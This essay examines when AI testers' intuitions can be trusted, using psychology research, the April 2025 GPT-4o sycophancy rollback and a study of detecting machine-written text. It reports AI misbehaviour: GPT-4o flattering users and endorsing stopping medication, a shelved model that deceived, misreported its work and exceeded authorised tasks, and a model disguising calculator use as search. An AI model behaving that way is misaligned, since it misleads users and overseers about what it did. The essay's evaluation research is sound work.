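# When to Trust Experienced Testers' Intuitions About AI Models

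## When expert intuition can be trusted

Intuitive expertise is the ability to judge a situation quickly and correctly without working through the reasons. Psychologists have looked for it in chess masters, firefighters, nurses and stockbrokers, and have found it in some occupations but not others. The question now is whether people who test AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have it too. A tester is anyone who interacts with a model to judge it, whether a developer's employee, an outside specialist or a practised user. Testers often get the impression within a few exchanges that a model is good, bad or slightly off. Developers then have to decide how much weight to give that impression, as OpenAI did before releasing a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

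### How people test models

The standard way to compare models is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as programming problems with tests that the code must pass. Testers also use vibe checks, informal hands-on sessions in which they judge how a model feels to use. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about this practice, which the paper calls vibe-testing. Nearly all had a technical background, and 92% used AI tools every day. Of those who answered, 82% had vibe-tested a model. Almost three quarters said they try tasks from their own work, 65% compare the answers of different models, 49% look at tone or personality, and 39% rerun a prompt to see whether the answer is consistent. Half make up their prompts as they go, and only 18% keep a "golden prompt", one fixed test that they always use to judge a model quickly.

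The 82% is not a reliable estimate for users in general, because the researchers recruited through posts on X and Reddit, and people who vibe-test are more likely to answer such posts. The survey also found that 86% of respondents had used a model that felt much better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested. They may have noticed something that benchmarks miss, or they may have been wrong. We can't tell which from the survey, because the researchers didn't ask whether respondents later found out if their impression was correct.

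Itzhak and colleagues also ran an experiment suggesting that a tester's verdict on a model depends heavily on who is asking and for what. They rewrote short Python problems to suit four imaginary users, then had language models judge which of two answers served each user better. For the imaginary beginner, GPT-5.1 won only 3% of comparisons against the weaker GPT-OSS-20B on the original wording. It won 77% when the prompt reflected the beginner's needs, but only 6% with a neutral rewording. The exact numbers should be treated with caution, because a small check against human judges was inconclusive for the rewritten prompts. Still, a tester who tries tasks from her own job learns mostly whether a model is good for her work, which is a different question from whether it is good for the people who will use it.

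### Intuition as recognition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein asked when professionals' intuitions are worth trusting. They came from rival schools and had expected to disagree.

Gary Klein belongs to the school of naturalistic decision making, which studies skilled people at their work. The school grew out of research on chess masters, who almost immediately see promising moves that weaker players often never consider. In the 1980s Klein and his colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting companies and found that they usually thought of only one option, rather than comparing two as the researchers had expected. The commanders imagined carrying it out and went ahead if it seemed to work. If it didn't, they altered it, and they turned to the next most plausible option only when they couldn't fix the first.

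Daniel Kahneman's school, heuristics and biases, studies the errors people make when they judge by mental shortcuts. Its sceptical view of experts goes back to Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies comparing human forecasters, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better in almost every case. Kahneman read Meehl's book a year later, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he got to know each candidate and could predict how well the man would do. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt the same confidence with each new candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

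Klein's and Kahneman's schools disagreed partly because they used different standards. Klein's compares a professional with the best of her colleagues, while Kahneman's compares her with the best formula anyone can build from the same information. An experienced clinician can do better than a novice but worse than the formula. The same could be true of testers, so showing that experienced testers outperform beginners isn't enough to show that their judgments are accurate.

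Kahneman and Klein both accepted a definition by Herbert Simon, who had studied chess players. A situation provides a cue, an observable feature that the expert may or may not notice consciously. The cue gives access to information in memory, and the information supplies the answer. Intuition, Simon wrote, is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A small child recognises a dog this way without being able to say how, and nurses in a neonatal ward sense an infection this way before the blood test shows it. By this definition, intuition has limits, because nobody can recognise a pattern that isn't there or one that they have never had the chance to learn. Kahneman and Klein derive their two conditions from these limits.

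### The first condition: valid cues

An environment has high validity when its cues have a stable relation to later events or to the outcomes of possible actions. A building that is about to collapse in a fire very probably gives early signs, even if no one has ever listed them, and a commander who has fought enough fires can learn to recognise them. A stock trader has no such stable cues to learn, so talent and long practice don't help. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have driven up the price. Kahneman and Klein also consider long-range political forecasting a low-validity environment, citing Philip Tetlock's study, in which experts' forecasts over many years were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

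A slight change in the question can turn a task where expert intuition is reliable into one where it isn't. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a financial analyst who can soundly value a company from its earnings, research spending and competition, but cannot say whether its share price will go up, even though both judgements draw on the same knowledge. Similarly, a tester who can tell whether a model's code fits a project may well be unable to say whether the public will still like the model after three months.

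A high-validity environment can still be uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity game because the best player, though she loses many hands, picks favourable bets more often than the others and improves with practice. A single verdict, whether a mistake or a celebrated catch, is therefore weak evidence of a tester's skill. Even in an environment with no validity, some people will be right several times in a row by luck, and they tend to mistake that luck for skill. Distinguishing luck from skill requires a long run of verdicts with known outcomes.

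### The second condition: practice with feedback

People can use valid cues only if they have had the opportunity to learn them. Learning them takes prolonged practice, with feedback that Kahneman and Klein describe as "both rapid and unequivocal". Feedback here means information about whether a particular judgement was right. The amount of practice needed varies enormously. Researchers have estimated that chess masters need 10,000 hours, while a child learns to tell dogs from cats after seeing a modest number of them.

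Weather forecasters get about the best feedback of any profession. Larrick and Feiler describe how a forecaster predicts rain, finds out within 24 hours whether it rained, and repeats this daily for years. In one study, it rained 90% of the times that forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain. This match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. Clinical psychologists, by contrast, may never learn for certain whether a patient had the condition they diagnosed, and they perform only marginally better than novices.

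Feedback can also be one-sided. A manager sees how the people she hired turn out but hears nothing more of those she rejected, so she cannot compare the two groups to learn whether the qualities she looks for predict success.

Feedback does the most harm to intuition when it is plentiful and misleading. Robin Hogarth, a psychologist of judgement, calls a setting with such feedback a wicked environment. His example is a physician in a New York hospital in the early 20th century who was known for spotting typhoid fever in its earliest stages. The physician believed he could detect the disease by feeling patients' tongues, and he went from patient to patient without washing his hands. The patients he picked out fell ill because he had infected them, so his intuition was worthless despite his excellent record.

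*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) later made the idea more precise by distinguishing the setting in which a person learns from the setting in which they apply the lesson. The environment is kind if the two settings match or differ only by chance, and wicked if they differ systematically. The paper's running example is a personnel manager who has learned from past applicants how test scores relate to job performance. The table lists the paper's four kinds of systematic mismatch; the parallels in the last column are not from the paper.

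| Mismatch | The personnel manager | A possible parallel in model testing |
|---|---|---|
| Some cases are missing from the learning setting | Low scorers never get the job, so the manager never sees how they would have done | A model that testers reject never reaches the public, so nobody learns whether users would have liked it |
| The cases have changed since | The best applicants stop coming, and the manager does not realise it | A tester learned the faults of last year's models, and this year's have others |
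| Events after the judgement alter the outcome | The chosen candidates get excellent mentors and do well for that reason | The developer changes the model after a tester's warning, and no complaints follow whether or not the warning was right |
| The cue has no relation to the outcome | The manager goes by physical appearance | A tester goes by fluent style on a task where style has no relation to accuracy |

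Years of experience are a poor credential on their own because seeing more cases reduces chance differences between the setting where people learn and the one where they apply what they learned, but may not reduce systematic differences. People also tend to assume that the two settings match, and even someone who knows that cases are missing has no obvious way to correct for them. Hogarth and colleagues also mention the "hot stove" effect, in which a manager drops a new process after a bad start and so never discovers whether it would have worked. Similarly, a tester who abandons a model after one poor session never finds out whether it would have done better in later ones.

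They use "wicked" for feedback that is poor or missing as well as misleading. Misleading feedback is worse for testers than missing feedback, because it teaches them the wrong lessons instead of leaving them roughly where they started. A veteran who learned from misleading feedback may therefore be a worse guide than a newcomer.

### Which professions develop skill

The psychologist James Shanteau had already looked for the tasks on which experts do well in *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992). He started from a contradiction in the research. Studies of decisions portrayed experts as biased and error-prone, while cognitive science portrayed them as better than novices in nearly every respect. He thought both were right about the experts they had studied. Decision researchers had mostly picked people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists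 had mostly picked people whose subject matter doesn't change, such as physicists. Kahneman and Klein report how he sorted the professions.

| Performance of experienced practitioners | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
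| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

The first group differs from the second in having predictable outcomes, ample experience and good feedback, much as we would expect from the two conditions. Shanteau added that people develop skill more easily when what they judge stays the same, as a soil sample does, than when it changes.

Language models are hard to place on this scale. A particular version of a model is an artefact, and a tester can ask it the same question as often as she likes, which no psychiatrist can do with a patient. But its answers can differ from one run to the next, and developers keep replacing versions, so the cues that revealed a fault in one may be absent from the next. Hogarth and colleagues point out that people can learn changes that follow a pattern, such as the seasons. Whether successive models change in a pattern that testers can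 learn is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between, say, prose style and factual error.

The third row of the table illustrates what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise, which is real skill at some of a profession's tasks and none at others that look similar. Auditors do well with hard figures such as accounts receivable but may do much worse with signs of fraud. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail. Kahneman and Klein believe this mixture is typical. If so, asking whether someone is a good tester is too coarse. A programmer who runs a model's code finds out in seconds whether it works, and after a few hundred attempts she may be able to sense when it will fail, but that experience doesn't teach her whether the model flatters people who confide in it over several weeks.

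### Why confidence is a poor guide

Evidence suggests that testers cannot reliably judge which of their own intuitions to trust by how sure they feel. According to Larrick and Feiler, when people say they are 90% confident of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. Kahneman and Klein explain that skilled intuitions and mere mental shortcuts both come to mind suddenly and without reasons, so people cannot tell them apart by how they feel. Confidence depends largely on whether the pieces of evidence agree with one another, so five weak pieces that repeat the same thing can produce more confidence than two solid ones that conflict.

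A common shortcut is to answer an easier question in place of a hard one. When asked to guess the grade average of Julie, a graduating student who read fluently at age four, most people immediately think of a grade about as impressive as her early reading, although early reading predicts grades only weakly. Similarly, a tester asked whether a model will serve millions of users well could easily answer instead whether she enjoyed her last half hour with it, without noticing the switch.

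The sense that something is out of place is an important exception. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to notice an abnormal situation as a mark of real expertise, because the expert is detecting a break in an external pattern. People are bad at working out by introspection where their judgement came from. When someone who has used many models says "this feels slightly off", that may therefore be a good reason to investigate, but it is much weaker evidence about what is wrong or how much it matters.

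In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein similarly says that people should treat a gut feeling as an important data point, then deliberately test it by trying to rule things out. Kahneman is warier, especially of intuitions about problems that are unique or nearly so, and would delay intuition until the other information is in. Klein likes checklists for repetitive tasks in predictable settings, while Kahneman thinks people need them most where validity is low, to curb overconfidence. Kahneman's caution seems the better default for a new kind of model fault, because no tester has seen it before.

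### Where formulas beat people

Where cues are weak, simple formulas tend to do better than people. The largest comparison that Kahneman and Klein cite is a 2000 review by William Grove and colleagues. It covered 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judgement with mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, there was no difference in 65, and people were more accurate in only 8.

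Much of the advantage that formulas have over experts comes from consistency. Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970. He had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and for each clinician he fitted a formula that imitated how that clinician weighted the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used no information that the clinician lacked, but unlike the clinician, it gave the same answer to the same profile every time. Formulas also benefit from statistical analysis, which can pick up cues too weak for anyone to notice in daily practice.

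Kahneman and Klein do not conclude that clinicians are incompetent. These studies contain no case of clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula had found. People with experience and quick feedback find strong cues by themselves, except in wicked environments. The results apply where cues are weak or the outcome is rare. Banks, for example, now largely use formulas to decide on personal loans. Few borrowers default, and this low base rate (how often something occurs among all cases) makes defaulters hard to pick out. A tester looking for a fault that few models have faces a similar difficulty.

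Formulas often can't replace testers, though. A formula needs a reliable measure of the outcome, a stock of similar past cases, and conditions stable enough that it won't soon be obsolete. For code, a good set of tests comes close to providing a reliable measure, but tone, tact and flattery are much harder to measure. The rapid turnover of models also makes the other two requirements harder to meet.

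### Two questions for each case

How much weight an experienced tester's intuition deserves depends on whether the model's behaviour offers cues with a stable relation to the property she is judging, and whether she finds out soon and unmistakably if her verdict was right. Both questions have to be asked separately for each property. If there are no valid cues, no tester has the skill, however many models she has tried, and the decision has to rest on something else. If the cues exist and only the feedback is missing, the skill is possible, and someone could arrange the feedback that the work itself doesn't provide.

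## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and what its testers could learn from it

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. Some of the company's testers had sensed before the launch that something was slightly off, and OpenAI later wrote that it should have paid closer attention to them. The episode is weaker evidence for trusting testers' intuitions than it seems, partly because of what the testers flagged and partly because a single launch can show very little about anyone's skill. The testers can't have learned much about their own skill from one launch either.

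### How OpenAI reviewed the update

OpenAI published its own account of the update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May, a week after the launch. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals rates the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' own interest.

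OpenAI reviewed its candidate models in four ways, three of which were offline evaluations, safety evaluations and A/B tests. Offline evaluations are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations, which can block a launch, focused mostly on the harm a malicious user might do and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version, and OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers they preferred in side-by-side comparisons, and how much they used the new version.

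The fourth was the vibe check, in which internal experts spent significant time talking with the model. OpenAI described them as experienced model designers who had internalised the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI wanted them to use their taste as well as their knowledge of the Spec, and hoped they would catch what the automated evaluations and A/B tests missed.

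The offline evaluations of the April update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But none of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy, and the A/B test was badly suited to detecting it because it measured users' approval, which sycophancy tends to increase. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users in training, so the test partly measured what the training had rewarded.

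The only bad news came from the vibe check, where, according to OpenAI, some expert testers indicated that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had to decide whether to withhold an update with good numbers because of a few people's subjective impressions. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users who had tried the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, recounts that one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which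 took about 24 hours.

### Whether the testers found the fault

Whether the testers' flag in April was a hit, that is, whether it identified a real fault, depends on what they meant by it. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. Flattery is partly a matter of tone, so a tester who disliked the gushing style was noticing part of the fault. But OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which goes well beyond style. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) mentions that the model endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. A tester who objected only to effusive prose had not predicted these harmful responses.

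So on OpenAI's account, the testers were right only by a generous standard, under which any complaint about an update counts if the update later goes wrong, and they missed the problem if they had to name the specific fault.

Employees gave the Times a different account. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the vibe check, and a member of the team said that the new version, known internally as HH, had felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If that is right, the testers' intuition correctly identified the fault before launch.

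The two accounts may be compatible. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, so people could have talked about it on Slack without anyone recording it as a finding of the vibe check. Hindsight may also have shaped the employees' memories, since their account was published seven months after the problem had become widely known as sycophancy. OpenAI would also look less careless for overriding a vague unease than an explicit warning. Dated notes of what each tester wrote before 24 April would settle the matter, but neither account includes any. In July 2025, Georgetown Law listed among its open questions what internal reports existed from expert testers and who had been accountable for authorising the release.

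### How a vague flag comes to look right

Neither account gives the number of testers, how many of them were uneasy, or how often the same people had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Without those figures, we can learn little from the fact that some testers had doubts. Suppose that ten people test every update, and each flags one update in five as slightly off, at random. After any bad update, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them had flagged it and a 62% chance that at least two had. An investigation would usually find testers who had flagged the update, even though none of them had any skill at spotting bad ones. The team size and flag rate are invented, but a company with a sizeable team and no record of how often its testers flag updates couldn't rule out something similar.

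The vague wording also made the testers' warning hard to prove wrong, because "slightly off" would have fitted almost any fault. If the updated model's answers had contained more invented facts or been curt, the uneasy testers would have seemed just as perceptive. If users had loved the update, few people would have remembered the unease, and nobody would have published an account of the testers who got it wrong.

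Later accounts made the testers' concern sound more definite. OpenAI wrote that, looking back, their assessments had hinted at something important and picked up on a blind spot in its metrics. On the same day, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in a link post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025), that OpenAI's biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. By the end of July, Georgetown Law was citing the "slightly off" remark as a sign that OpenAI had deployed the update "despite recognized issues". All three may be right about the decision to launch, since unexplained unease among experienced testers is a good reason to look harder first. We can judge from this case whether OpenAI should have investigated, but not whether its testers can tell good updates from bad ones.

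A more specific warning would have been more useful. If a tester had predicted, "This version will praise bad business plans more often than the last one," a colleague could have confirmed or refuted it that afternoon by giving both versions the same hundred bad plans.

### Thousands of answers, five launches

Testers make two kinds of judgement and get very different feedback on each. A tester may judge thousands of single answers in a year. She can check some at once, by running the code or looking up the fact. Others take longer, and a few she can never check, such as whether advice helped the person who asked for it. But many have clear outcomes, and on the kinds she can check, she can get the rapid and unequivocal feedback that Kahneman and Klein require.

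When a tester judges whether a model is ready to launch, she has to predict how it will behave with hundreds of millions of people, including people unlike her, in conversations that may go on for weeks. Launches are also rare. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year.

We would need to see a tester judge 18 bad updates to find out whether she is good at launches, if being good means flagging 80% of bad updates rather than the 50% she could flag by tossing a coin. A reasonable pass mark is 13 flagged out of 18. A coin-tosser would reach it only 4.8% of the time, and the good tester would reach it 87% of the time (the power of a one-sided exact binomial test at the 5% level). With fewer bad updates, the good tester's chance of passing a test at that level drops below 80%.

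OpenAI has not said what share of its updates are bad. If we assume one in ten, it would take 180 updates to collect 18 bad ones, or 36 years at five updates a year. The result depends heavily on both that share and the pace of releases.

| Assumed share of bad updates | Updates needed to collect 18 bad ones | Years at 5 updates a year | Years at 20 updates a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 180 | 36 | 9 |
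| One in five | 90 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Two in five | 45 | 9 | 2.25 |

The bottom row is plausible. When OpenAI withdrew the April update, it restored a version from late March, called GG internally. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote afterwards that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, which includes GG. If both updates count as bad and both are among the five, two in five updates were bad in that first year. But nine years is still longer than ChatGPT has existed.

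An exceptional tester could prove her skill sooner. Flagging five bad updates without missing one would be enough, because someone tossing a coin would do that only once in 32 tries. But if one update in ten is bad, it would still take 50 updates, or ten years, to see five bad ones.

Even if we count it as a full hit, flagging the April 2025 update is only weak evidence that a tester is good. The 80% tester is 1.6 times as likely to flag a bad update as the 50% tester. If we first thought the tester who flagged the update was equally likely to be either, her flag should raise the probability that she is the 80% tester from 50% to only 62%.

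This counts only the bad updates, so a tester who flagged every update would get a perfect score. To judge a tester, we also need her verdicts on the good updates. The percentage of correct verdicts would still be a poor measure, because if one update in ten is bad, a tester who approves every update without testing it is right 90% of the time.

The tester has the same problem in learning from experience. If one update in ten is bad, she can expect to see two or three bad ones in five years. By the time she sees a third, the model will be several generations newer, and the cues she learned from the first may no longer help her recognize a bad update.

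### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even these estimates are too optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that every verdict can eventually be compared with its outcome. The developer's decision and the tester's verdict both affect what anyone finds out.

| The tester's verdict | The developer launches | The developer holds the model back |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a bad update | A hit, which complaints may reveal | No public outcome, so users never confirm the hit |
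| Flags a good update | A false alarm, but nothing happens and probably nobody records it | No public outcome, and the false alarm can pass for prudence |
| Passes a bad update | A miss, which complaints may reveal | No public outcome, because something else stopped the launch |
| Passes a good update | A correct verdict, but nothing happens to draw attention to it | No public outcome, so a correct verdict goes unconfirmed |

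The whole right-hand column is missing from public experience. People notice the failures in the left-hand column, so they remember the testers who foresaw them and perhaps those who didn't. But a flag on an update that turned out fine is forgotten unless someone writes it down. People therefore remember hits and misses but few false alarms, which makes a tester who is uneasy about everything look good.

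Giving testers more power makes the record of their judgments less complete. If a tester who flags 80% of bad updates could veto any launch, she would stop about 14 out of 18 bad updates and let about 4 through. The public would never see the updates she stopped, including good ones she stopped by mistake. Outsiders would see only her four or so failures and the good updates she approved. The developer could keep testing the models she stopped, but it would not learn how users would have reacted to them.

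GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent example of a model without a public outcome. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more prone than its predecessor to what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour, and that in some internal tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to exceed its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it reported its work to users. These were alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within what people have authorised and is honest about what it does. The decision did not rest on vibe checks, so it isn't evidence about testers' intuition. But if a developer shelved a model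 because of a tester's unease, there would be no public outcome in that case either.

A later release can't show whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have been dangerous. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI meant to keep the underlying model for further training instead of launching it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after it had scrapped GPT-6.1 to establish stronger safeguards. If GPT-6.2 behaves well, OpenAI may have fixed a dangerous model, or GPT-6.1 may have been fine to release.

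Some launched models also have no clear outcome for months. The GG version had been out since late March without the public outcry that HH met in April, and its faults came to light slowly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, Altman and other executives received many puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. A tester who had approved GG would have heard nothing for weeks and might reasonably have concluded that she was right.

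The quickest feedback on the April update, a positive A/B test, was misleading. Testers who used it to check whether their unease was justified would have concluded that it wasn't. The public outcry corrected that impression within three days. An update with a subtler fault may cause no outcry, and the A/B result may be the only feedback testers get. Over the years, they could learn to prefer whatever users like at first, which would make them worse at the job OpenAI wanted them to do. Hogarth's wicked environments include this kind of misleading feedback. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's testers got worse in this way, but an obvious precaution would be to avoid treating A/B results as the correct answers for vibe checks.

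The order of the checks matters for a similar reason. OpenAI lists the vibe check before the A/B test, whereas Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it as a further test after HH had won with users. If testers know the A/B result before they try a model, their verdict is no longer independent of it. They will find it harder to flag a model that won, and may pass it only because it won.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has followed up

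After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give qualitative judgements more weight. It would formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and metrics such as A/B tests looked good. Spot checks and interactive testing would count for more in the final decision. The company also planned better offline evaluations, new checks for sycophancy, fuller notes on what each update changed, and sometimes an opt-in "alpha" phase in which users could try a model early.

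OpenAI didn't say how much weight a flag would get, how many testers would have to agree, or what would happen if they disagreed. Outsiders also couldn't check whether the company had kept its promises. Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 because of test results, which fits its promise to treat deception as a blocking concern but doesn't show what it does when only the testers are worried.

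OpenAI promised to listen to its testers more, but it didn't promise to record their verdicts and how they turned out, which would show how often the testers are right. Giving testers more weight is reasonable if their warnings are usually right, but OpenAI was relying on one case that it remembered because it had ended badly.

OpenAI has since published a careful check of launch forecasts against what happened after release, though the forecasts came from an automated method, not testers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent conversations with a model already in use, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next answer. Another language model grades the answers for particular kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate of each kind is the forecast. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers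 grade its real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of tools. They froze the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although the method included a change they had made after the model's release. The results were mixed. Where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before. But on their preregistered overall measure for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest miss was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases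 per 100,000 turns, and the real figure was 35.2.

Because the forecast was a number, the researchers could see that it was wrong by a factor of about 21 and look for the cause. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one. A tester who says "slightly off" never learns how wrong she was or why. The researchers also got 20 checkable forecasts from one launch. A tester who wrote down 20 specific predictions for each of five updates a year would have 100 outcomes a year to learn from. The 20 predictions for each update would not be fully independent, since one misreading of the model could spoil several at once, but the 100 outcomes would still give her far more feedback than five overall verdicts.

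The simulation could even supply some of the evidence that is missing when a developer holds a model back. The candidate can answer real users' messages without any user seeing the answers, so a colleague could count how often it flatters people and compare that with what the tester predicted. However, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the rarest behaviour the method can be expected to measure at about one message in 200,000. The method also covers only one answer at a time, so it can't show how a person responds to a month of flattery.

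### Whether skill on answers carries over to launches

Someone who trusts experienced testers has a good reply to the arithmetic. A tester who has learned from thousands of cases to recognise a flattering answer should notice when a new model gives more of them, and she doesn't need 18 bad launches to learn this. HH seems to support this, since the fault was visible in single replies, such as the encouragement for the cereal cafe. People in other professions also apply what they learned from small, frequent cases to large, rare ones.

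The reply is plausible, but it depends on more than testers' skill at judging answers. First, testers have to see the answers that reveal the problem. People who try prompts from their own work, as most of those in the survey by Itzhak and colleagues did, may never ask for the kind of personal advice that a sycophantic model handles worst. OpenAI admitted that using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

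A tester also has to notice when a behaviour becomes more frequent, which is much harder than recognising a single instance of it. Suppose the old model flatters in 2% of its answers and the new one in 6%, and she reads 50 answers from each and recognises flattery perfectly. About one time in five, the new model will show her at most one flattering answer, and about one time in four, the old model will show her two or more. She can therefore easily miss a tripling in the rate of flattery in an afternoon of testing. A blatant change like HH's is easier to notice, so it is a poor guide to how testers would do with a subtle one.

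Testers also have to judge how the change will affect people. They can't tell from the answers whether 6% flattery is a harmless irritation or a danger to someone in distress. Kahneman and Klein's fractionated expertise seems most likely here, since a tester can be good at judging answers and still be unable to predict their consequences.

To find out whether skill at judging single answers carries over to judging whole models, a developer would have to score the same testers on both. It would first measure how well each tester judges answers whose faults are already known. Then, before seeing any A/B results, the testers would judge a series of models, naming the fault they expect in each and how sure they are. The developer would keep every verdict, including the false alarms, and compare it with what later happened. If the testers who judged answers better also judged models better, that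 would support the reply.

Comparing many testers on the same updates would provide more data, because each bad update would yield a verdict from every tester, but it would still require several bad updates. After April 2025, OpenAI could have started by checking whether the testers who felt uneasy had been better at judging answers than those who didn't. With only one update, however, a difference between the two groups might only mean that the uneasy testers disliked flattery, and the next bad update may have nothing to do with flattery.

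## Recognising machine-written text with and without experience

Recognising machine-written text is a good task for checking whether experience with models gives people a real skill. There is a definite answer to whether a person or a language model wrote an article, unlike whether a model was ready to launch, and researchers can test the same reader hundreds of times. The task also resembles part of a tester's job, since she reads a model's answers all day and learns their patterns.

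### How nine readers judged the articles

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, compared readers who often used language models for writing with readers who didn't. The study used 150 short English non-fiction articles from eight American publications, including the New York Times and Scientific American, and a counterpart to each that a model wrote from the same title and subtitle. The readers, who were freelancers from Upwork, saw each article without its title, decided whether a person or a machine had written it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and explained their decision in a paragraph.

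The 300 articles came in five sets of 60, each half human-written and half machine-written. All nine readers judged the first set, for which GPT-4o had written the machine half. The four who did not use models for writing caught 56.7% of the machine-written articles but also wrongly flagged about half of the human ones (51.7% in the paper's table, 52.5% in its text), so they did little better than chance. The other five, whom the paper calls experts, caught 92.7% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones (4.0% in the table, 3.3% in the text). The text's figure matches the individual scores.

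The non-experts did not realise how badly they were doing. Their confidence averaged 4.03 out of 5, against 4.39 for the experts, so confidence would have been very little help in deciding which of two readers to trust.

Only the experts judged the other four sets, which Russell and colleagues designed to be progressively harder. Averaging the individual scores in the paper gives these results.

| Source of the machine-written half | Machine articles caught (average expert) | Human articles wrongly flagged (average expert) | Machine articles caught (majority vote) |
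|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 3.3% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic | 94.0% | 10.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, with every sentence paraphrased | 94.7% | 4.0% | 100% |
| o1-pro, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering | 79.3% | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| o1-pro, with instructions for sounding human | 74.0% | 7.3% | 100% |

By majority vote, the five experts missed one article in 300 and wrongly flagged none, which was better than any of them did alone. Of the automatic detectors in the study, only the commercial detector Pangram did about as well.

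### Why the novices' cues misled them

The readers' explanations show that non-experts took any "fancy" or unusual word as a sign of a machine, while experts looked for particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Unusual words could hardly distinguish the human articles from the machine-written ones, because professional journalists wrote the human articles and they use unusual words too. Non-experts also attributed neutral prose to a machine, which made them flag many human articles, since most news editors ask for neutrality.

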